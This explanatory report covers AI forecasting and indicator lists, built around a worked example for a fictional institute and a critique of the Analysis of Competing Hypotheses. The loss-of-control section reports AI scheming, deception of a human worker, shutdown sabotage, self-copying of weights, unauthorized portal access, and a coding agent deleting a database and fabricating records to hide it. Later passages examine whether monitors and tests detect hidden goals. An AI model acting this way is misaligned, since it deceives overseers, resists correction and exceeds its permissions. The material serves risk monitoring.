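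They were in a minority. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most underestimated growth in benchmark scores and revenue, but were about right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

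Todd traces his errors to two habits. When progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Wexcombe's staff avoided this second mistake by asking what would happen if scores tripled, as well as if they rose by another 6 tasks.

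None of these records shows whose long-range predictions to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result from the AI Digest survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is a reason to trust someone's forecast for the next year, but it gives little reason to trust their forecast for 2040.

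### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its forecasts have become outdated almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, a new model reached 33%, the experts' forecast for 2030. The set was small, so a few extra solutions changed the percentage substantially.

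In spring 2026 the panel again forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in the nine months since the first survey, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of those who took part both times stayed within a point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

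The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task an AI system can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

The summer surveys asked what would happen if AI progress was slow or rapid. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Conditional questions like this are useful to an organization that can't tell how fast AI will progress but wants to know which of its plans depend on that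 speed.

Some experts revised their forecasts much more sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term refers to a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected such a system soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

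In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the fastest version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later. METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the new forecasts may also need correcting.

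Others' forecasts moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He argues that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. People who never wrote down what would change their minds will find it hard to check whether this criticism applies to them.

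A dated log of forecast changes lets readers check later which of the reasons for each change held up. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed the reasons, including results from three new models and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons. Wexcombe could keep a similar log in a shared document, recording the date, the old and new probabilities, and a one-sentence reason for each change.

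### Where scored forecasts fall short

A benchmark can't measure further progress once models score near the maximum. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% around the start of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Wexcombe's benchmark could also reach that point, so the table has a separate question about it. High scores may also not carry over to real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code. Wexcombe could add a question about events in the world, such as whether a maintainer will report an attack that used an open-weight model.

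The organization that defines a measure may later change or drop it. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Careless wording can also spoil the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how the institute had presented a question, which asked what forecasters would later judge to have happened. Wexcombe should ask someone who did not write its questions to say what evidence would settle each one and to name a second source in case the first disappears.

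Scores also cover only the questions that someone asked. Before June 2026, an evaluator could have forecast every major benchmark correctly and still have had no question about an AI agent getting into a government website without its developer noticing. A monthly review can catch some of these gaps. Wexcombe's staff would list the month's most important developments and count how many fell under an existing question. If most did not, better forecasting of the old questions would not help much. People outside the organization can suggest new questions, since they are less likely to share its assumptions.

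Finally, an accurate forecast can make no difference to what anyone does. Before opening a question, the director should write down how the plan would change if the answer were 5%, 15% or 40%. If the plan would be the same in all three cases, the staff should drop the question. For example, Wexcombe's director would ignore a 5% chance that an open-weight model matches today's best restricted one by July. At 15%, the director would keep the plan but want to hear quickly if the chance was rising, and at 40% would immediately move staff to help software maintainers. Mowshowitz recommends that plans survive both fast and slow progress, so a plan shouldn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives in 2027.

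## Building a list of indicators and keeping it useful

Wexcombe's forecasts close on 31 July, and if the plan is wrong, staff who look at them only then will find out too late. Until then, somebody has to watch for evidence that would raise or lower the 15% estimate. An indicator is something observable, named in advance, that would suggest a given development is more likely. An indication is an observed instance of an indicator. Choosing indicators in advance is the hard part, because almost anything looks like a sign after the event.

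### Working backwards from the event

American intelligence agencies drew up their first indicator lists in the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other crises made them want early warning of war. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 still caught them largely by surprise. Within weeks the government set up an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, which met at least once a week and reported directly to the heads of intelligence and to policy officials. It had a full-time staff for most of its 25 years, and Grabo was a senior researcher for it throughout.

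Analysts start with the event they fear and work backwards. An army can't invade without bringing its units up to strength, moving them forward and stocking fuel and ammunition. Each of these steps leaves traces, such as call-up notices, crowded railways and new bans on travel near the border. Analysts list the traces, assign each one to somebody who can see it, and regularly note which have appeared.

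Analysts also need to note which steps have not been taken. Troop movements are the easiest step to see, and Grabo points out that they may be complete well before the supplies are in place. An analyst who records the tanks but not the missing fuel tends to warn too early.

Someone also needs to keep track of what happened months ago, because in a crisis the analysts who write the daily reports have no time to go back through old files. Grabo thinks the most accurate warnings usually come from people who have reviewed weeks or months of evidence in depth. She suggests keeping a single chronology of military and political events, including anomalies nobody can yet explain.

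### One list that helped and one that misled

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union wanted to stop political reforms in Czechoslovakia. In late July it announced a large supply exercise in its western regions, called up reservists and took trucks from civilian work. The call-up and the requisitioned trucks are among the first things Grabo would look for. American analysts followed the buildup closely, and by early August the CIA judged that the Soviet army was ready to invade if Soviet leaders chose to.

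That was correct and useful, but it didn't show what the leaders would choose. On 3 August they signed a joint declaration with the Czechoslovak leaders, and the crisis seemed to be over. The invasion on the night of 20 August surprised much of Washington.

Grabo considers political signs weaker evidence than military ones because a country needs to take few political steps before it attacks and can easily fake the ones it takes. But she considers the political context the best guide to intentions, so a list of indicators can't leave it out. She also says that no warning would have changed the military outcome in Czechoslovakia.

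The Soviet Union's own list did harm. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings and for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. They had to report anything alarming even if they doubted that an attack was coming, which made Moscow more alarmed. Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

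The KGB had also worked backwards from the event, reasoning that a country expecting nuclear war might well stock up on blood and keep its officials at work all night. But officials work late for many other reasons, so the KGB could learn almost nothing from lit windows about whether war was coming.

### Five tests for an indicator

| Test | Question to ask | An indicator that fails |
|---|---|---|
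| Observable | Can anyone here see it, with the access we have? | For an outsider, how much of a developer's research its own AI does |
| Early | Would it leave time to act? | Attacks that are already under way |
| Diagnostic | Is it much more likely if the event is coming than if it isn't? | Lights burning late in a ministry |
| Hard to fake | Could someone produce the sign without the real thing? | A high place on a public leaderboard |
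| Owned | Which named person will look, and when? | "Staff should keep an eye on new papers" |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND, describes how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released to the public, so the leaderboard would have misled an analyst who used it to judge the public model.

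Few indicators pass every test, because the early signs of an event usually have other explanations and the unmistakable ones tend to come late. A list therefore needs both kinds, so that staff can use the early signs to decide where to look harder and the late ones to confirm or dismiss what they suspect.

### A list for loss of control of AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied the method to loss of control. It defines this as a situation in which an AI system goes beyond its authorized limits and its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the harm. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators, based mainly on four closed-door expert meetings, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises.

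| Indicator | Meaning | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply | Models acted differently when they could tell that researchers were testing them |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users | Models learned to target users who were easy to manipulate, even if only 2% were |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots |
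| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Taking access or resources beyond what operators allow | None assigned, though some models copied what they believed were their own weights to another server |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that fits the training but not the intention | An agent trained to collect coins at the right-hand end of a game level ignored them when they were elsewhere |
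| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safe behavior after release | Research on safety-trained models that changed over time |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. That claim was slightly too strong in February, because they don't label any of their cases as unauthorized resource acquisition. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal in June is a clear case of it.

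If everything on a list has already happened, another sighting adds little information. The answer to "has anyone seen an AI system deceive people?" will be the same next year whether the danger grows or shrinks. The categories are also very broad. Goal misgeneralization covers both the agent in the coin game and coding assistants that write insecure software, and neither is close to escaping anyone's control.

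The institute's warning levels partly solve this problem because they are based on where the behavior appears, how often it appears and how much harm it does. At level 0, nobody has seen the behavior, and at level 1, it appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and the harm is large-scale.

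However, it is hard to tell which level applies because the institute joins many of the criteria with "and/or" and doesn't define words such as "widespread". In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident, this belongs at level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it, as well as concealment and obvious harm, all of which are signs of level 4. They decline to say which level applied when they wrote, although their examples ruled out levels 0 and 1.

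Incident counts are also misleading while AI use is growing. If agents carry out ten times as many tasks and each task is half as likely to go wrong, there will be five times as many incidents. An organization that adopts this list should therefore record rates. It could count incidents per million tasks, or run the shutdown test on every new model and compare the result with o3's 79 in 100. Rates can go up or down, so they remain informative after a behavior is first seen.

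A falling rate of misbehavior in tests could mean that a model is safer or that it has become better at recognizing tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that found that models misbehave less when they realize they are being tested.

### Indicators tied to open questions

The RAND review, published in April 2026, chose its indicators to help with decisions. It first identified the questions on which forecasters disagree, then the evidence that would bear on each.

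| What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests that models can't pass from memory | Whether current methods are enough for general intelligence |
| The share of AI research tasks that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity, and how deeply businesses use AI | How long new abilities take to change the economy |
| The cost of training, and whether spending more still helps | Whether progress will slow as models grow |
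| Results on security tests, such as hacking and biology | Whether models can carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them |

Most of these indicators are quantities, so they remain useful after a single observation, while a yes-or-no indicator may not. They can also guide decisions. If AI is doing a rising share of AI research, a funder has a reason to move next year's grants forward. Another observed case of deception is much less useful to the funder. A developer watching its own agents would get more from the institute's list, because it can see the incidents and measure how often they happen.

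The review's account of current abilities went out of date almost at once. It said models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive fields, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same month. The indicators are still useful, but someone has to update the readings every month.

According to the review, developers are best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, and independent bodies such as METR should keep testing models. But some of the evidence is hard to interpret, even for insiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access to private data, but much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic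 then removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

People may still disagree about a threshold that was set in advance. Anthropic had defined an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models might have crossed it by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The RAND review warns against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires", partly because people argue about what a threshold means once a model reaches it.

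### How lists stop working

People get used to signs they see often. Fighters in Gaza had activated their SIM cards before, so a much larger activation in October 2023 looked like another exercise. Recording the size of each occurrence makes this mistake less likely, because an unusually large one is easier to notice.

People also tend to base lists on the last surprise. An organization might start testing every preview from a Chinese company after DeepSeek R1, or search its logs for government websites after the Medicare incident. These steps are sensible but wouldn't help much with a different kind of surprise. Whenever people review the list, they should therefore ask how the event could happen without the main indicator, as in the discussion of the Israeli model. Grabo's record of unexplained anomalies also helps, because it can include evidence that fits no existing category.

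Benchmarks also reach their ceilings, as FrontierMath nearly has. According to the RAND review, GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam questions in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test was barely useful for comparing them. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release.

Developers' private tests have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. An organization should introduce a harder test while the old one still works, and run both for a while to compare the scores.

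An organization can also choose measurements that are less sensitive to error. METR's time horizons, for example, depend on estimates of how long people take to do each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in these estimates could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An indicator such as "horizons are doubling twice as fast as last year" is therefore safer than "a model reaches a horizon of 40 hours". METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

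### When the method could not detect the danger

An indicator can show no warning because the danger is absent or because the method can't detect it. In August 2026 Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges limitations, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

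METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but published it without redactions.

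Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result would look the same in a report whether the tests catch such a goal 90% of the time or 10% of the time, but it would lower the chance to about 1% in the first case and only to about 9% in the second.

Nobody can yet say with confidence which case is closer to the truth. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has just taught them to do well on the tests. Anthropic bases part of its case on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but this claim may become less reassuring with each stronger model. An outside organization should therefore focus more on what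 the models can do than on their scores for good behavior.

Staff can check a method by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking colleagues who don't know what the fault is to find it. The share of planted faults they catch belongs on the list beside the indicator. The same idea works for automatic filters, which can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blogger, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks. Sending the filter a few forbidden requests every week would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

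### What AI tools add to monitoring

AI can read far more records than staff can, but a search that uses it can still miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the real internet, and found three break-ins to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

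The company then searched about 481 million records. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one record a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is good evidence that the search didn't miss many similar break-ins, but weak evidence that it didn't miss one or two, or incidents of another kind. A search that catches only three in four such incidents would still find all four known ones about 32% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

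The July search missed the fourth break-in because it did not cover the right records, so a cleverer reader would have missed it too. AI tools can't find evidence that nobody recorded or that a developer keeps private. Their independence is also doubtful when a model judges models like itself. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch errors in the argument, but a hidden fault in Claude could also affect the review.

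A small organization can safely use AI for repetitive work. A tool can search new papers every morning, run a benchmark on the day a model comes out, and suggest indicators that the staff have missed. A person should read a random sample of the papers and other items the tool rejected, since that is where its mistakes will be.

### Wexcombe's four indicators

Wexcombe wants early notice that an open-weight model will solve at least 24 of its 40 tasks by 31 July. Its staff work backwards from that result. Someone would first have to find a way to give an open-weight model the skill. Weaker versions would then probably appear, and attackers would start to use whatever they could download. Newspapers might report any of this. The staff choose one indicator for each of these developments and write a person's name beside it. The table gives only these people's roles, and all the details are invented.

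| Indicator | What counts | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| A. An open-weight model reaches 80% of the restricted model's score | At least 20 of the 40 tasks, since 80% of 24 is 19.2 | A tester, within three days of each release |
| B. A laboratory reports a cheap training method that transfers the skill | A paper showing that a weaker model gained most of a stronger one's skill at finding flaws, for under $100,000 | A researcher, every week, with an AI tool to search |
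| C. Alarmed press coverage | Three national newspapers in one week warn of hacking with open-weight models | The communications officer, every week |
| D. Attackers use open-weight models to find new flaws | A maintainer or security company confirms a case | The person who works with maintainers, in a monthly call |

A is easy to observe and hard to fake, as long as nobody outside Wexcombe sees the tasks. The score of 20 stays fixed even if a better restricted model comes out, because the forecast uses January's score of 24. But A may give little notice, because a single release could raise the best open-weight score from 9 to above 24, and A and the event would then happen on the same day. New software could also raise an old model's score, so the tester retests the best existing models whenever someone publishes a promising tool.

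B could come months earlier, but it is less certain. Results in papers are sometimes exaggerated, and a method that works in one laboratory may fail elsewhere. Wexcombe could try to reproduce the result on a small model before giving it much weight. A developer might keep such a method private, so a month without B is only mildly reassuring.

D is strong evidence that the skill has spread, but it appears only after attacks have begun. Attackers also have good reasons to hide which model they used, and some confirmed cases may involve flaws that a much weaker model could find.

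Indicator C fails most of the tests. Newspapers are likely to run alarming stories after any big announcement, including one about a restricted model, and journalists may repeat each other. Wexcombe keeps C on the list because the staff will read those stories anyway. Writing it down in January lets them decide calmly how little it should count.

Each month the four people make one of three entries: seen, looked for and not seen, or not looked for. In February, A's entry might be "four new models tested, best score 9" and D's might be "no call with maintainers this month". A's result is evidence that the gap remains. D's entry provides no evidence about attackers, but without it the director could easily have mistaken a blank space in the log for good news.

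## Turning indicators into a probability

In January, Wexcombe's staff gave a 15% chance that an open-weight model would solve 24 of their 40 tasks by 31 July. Suppose that by early March they have seen indicators A, B and C, and have looked for D without finding it. The chance has probably risen, but the director can't tell from the log whether it is now 20% or 80%.

The best-known method for weighing such evidence in intelligence work is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. It is a structured analytic technique, a fixed procedure intended to make analysts' reasoning explicit and reduce bias. After the failures over 9/11 and Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use such techniques. Experiments have found no sign that ACH makes analysts more accurate. A short calculation with odds avoids ACH's main faults, but someone has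 to estimate its inputs.

### How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

1. List every plausible hypothesis, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Going along each row, rate how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
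5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the smallest total against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if you read a few crucial pieces of evidence differently.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

Step 5 ignores all the evidence that supports a hypothesis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) illustrates the problem with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence.

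| | Ratings | ACH score | Sum of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Second hypothesis | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |

ACH ranks the second hypothesis higher, although four pieces of evidence strongly support the first and almost nothing supports the second. The rule may come from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single conflicting fact rarely rules out a claim about one particular case, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

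ACH also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived, and it doesn't define "consistent", so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose five facts count weakly against one hypothesis, at −1 each, and three count somewhat more strongly against another. An analyst who readily gives ratings of −2 will give one to each of the three, so the hypotheses score −5 and −6 and the analyst prefers the first. An analyst who rarely gives −2 will rate the three at −1 each, which makes the scores −5 and −3 and favors the second.

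### The trial with 50 British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a test problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The problem concerned a captured man from one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. If the traits are independent of each other, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, gives the correct chances as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written workings from the same trial in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

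| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for each tribe | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

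The difference in average error could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that ACH makes analysts less accurate, but it does give a reason to doubt that ACH helps. Both groups did poorly even though the problem supplied all the numbers they needed. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points.

Analysts trained in ACH were much better at judging which traits were useful for telling the tribes apart, but this did not improve their final answers. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and 19 counted consistent evidence as well. The trial therefore measured the effect of teaching analysts ACH and asking them to use it. Results might differ if analysts applied the method perfectly, but those at an organization that pays for the course will not.

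The researchers then made each analyst's judgments coherent by adjusting the four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst had answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, they took 5 points off each. Across both groups, this cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it further to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, and someone who ignored the traits and used the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 9.5, almost as good as the pooled answer of 50 analysts. Random answers also improved by a similar proportion after the same two corrections. Averaging mostly removed extreme errors, but it also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which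 it did not do for random answers.

Even so, the corrections take almost no effort. The scores also show how much an analyst can gain by starting from how common each possibility is, which most of the ACH group did not do.

### Later studies and the case for structure

Defenders of ACH can object that real analysts rarely receive exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a more realistic task, in which 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came partly from informants of varying reliability. People using ACH were no more consistent than people using no method, and they treated some evidence that favored neither hypothesis as if it favored one.

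*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) reports two further experiments, which tested ideas behind ACH rather than the full method. In the first, 161 students and staff at a British university read the same evidence in different layouts. They were more likely to rely only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had its own column, as in ACH, than when it had its own row. The second involved 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without ACH training. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 15% relied on inconsistent evidence and only 19% relied on supporting evidence, which is the bias ACH is meant to correct. Those who weighed both sides were the most likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

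Supporters of structured techniques value them for transparency as well as accuracy. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends ACH for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a commander can judge how sound an assessment is when its assumptions and rejected alternatives are written down. This is a good reason to record the reasoning. But in the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users produced a table that didn't match their own conclusion, and such a table could mislead the commander.

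The best evidence for structured techniques comes from RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), which reviewed 63 American intelligence reports. Roughly a quarter visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These reports generally considered a wider range of outcomes, which is desirable for anyone worried about strategic surprise. The others tended to assume that current trends would continue.

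The review was a small pilot, and Artner and colleagues did not measure whether the reports proved accurate. Analysts may also have chosen scenarios for subjects whose outcomes were already very uncertain. None of the reports visibly used ACH, so the review provides no evidence for that method. The earlier experiments it summarizes had mixed results. Structured testing of hypotheses made analysts markedly more accurate in one of a pair of experiments and had little effect in the other.

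Together, the studies suggest using structured methods to find hypotheses and record reasoning, but not using ACH's scores to decide which hypothesis is most likely. The British trial gave participants the hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed.

### Updating by odds

Wexcombe can calculate the effect of each indicator from two estimates. One is the probability of seeing it if the surprise is coming, meaning that an open-weight model will solve 24 tasks by 31 July. The other is the probability of seeing it if the surprise is not coming. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, a measure of the evidence's diagnostic value. The rule is then

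new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A forecast of 15% means odds of 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. The staff think there is a 60% chance that they would have seen indicator A by now if the surprise is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 3, so seeing the indicator multiplies the odds by 3, to 0.529. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 0.529 / 1.529, or about 35%.

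The same result is easier to see with whole numbers. Of 1,000 institutes in Wexcombe's position, 150 would face the surprise, and 90 of those would have seen A. The other 850 would not face it, but 170 of them would also have seen A. In total, 260 would have seen A, and 90 of those, or 35%, would face the surprise.

| Evidence | Probability if the surprise is coming | Probability if it is not | Ratio | New forecast |
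|---|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast | | | | 15% |
| A seen: an open-weight model solves 20 tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 35% |
| B seen: a paper reports a cheap training method | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 51% |
| C seen: alarmed press coverage | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 54% |
| D not seen: no confirmed attacks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37% |

C barely changes the forecast because newspapers would probably print alarming stories either way. The staff looked for D and didn't see it, which lowers the forecast a lot. They had expected to see D with probability 0.6 if the surprise was coming and 0.2 if it wasn't, so the probabilities of not seeing it are 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.5. If nobody had looked for D, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 54%.

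ACH would probably give a different answer. A and B each count against the hypothesis that no surprise is coming, and the absence of D counts against the hypothesis that one is. If each gets a rating of −1, the totals are −2 for no surprise and −1 for a surprise, so an analyst using ACH would conclude that a surprise is coming. The evidence favors that conclusion by about 3.4 to 1, but ACH leaves out the January odds, which were 5.7 to 1 against it.

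The probability should also fall as time passes without the event. If the event was equally likely in each of the six months and has not happened by the end of April, the 15% should have fallen to about 8% before any adjustment for indicators. The table leaves this out because only a few weeks have passed.

It is uncertain whether such calculations make people more accurate. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, tested a method that took people through Bayes's theorem in parts. Neither this method nor ACH improved their accuracy. Large gains again came from making the judgments coherent and averaging them.

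Two other studies are more encouraging. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to draw diagrams with whole numbers, like the 1,000 institutes above. Their answers became more coherent and closer to those given by Bayes's theorem, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, gave teams software that draws the links between causes and evidence and does the calculation. The teams outperformed individuals working without it by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, though the design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a team. The problems also stated the probabilities, whereas Wexcombe has to estimate its own.

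### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the open-weight model that triggered A was built with the training method that triggered B. Once the staff have seen the model's score, they learn little more from the paper on the method, so B's ratio might be 1.2 instead of 2.

| | If B is independent of A | If B mostly repeats A |
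|---|---|---|
| After A | 35% | 35% |
| After A and B | 51% | 39% |
| After all four indicators | 37% | 26% |

The director had planned to move staff at once if the forecast reached 40%. Double counting would have pushed the forecast past 40% in the second step.

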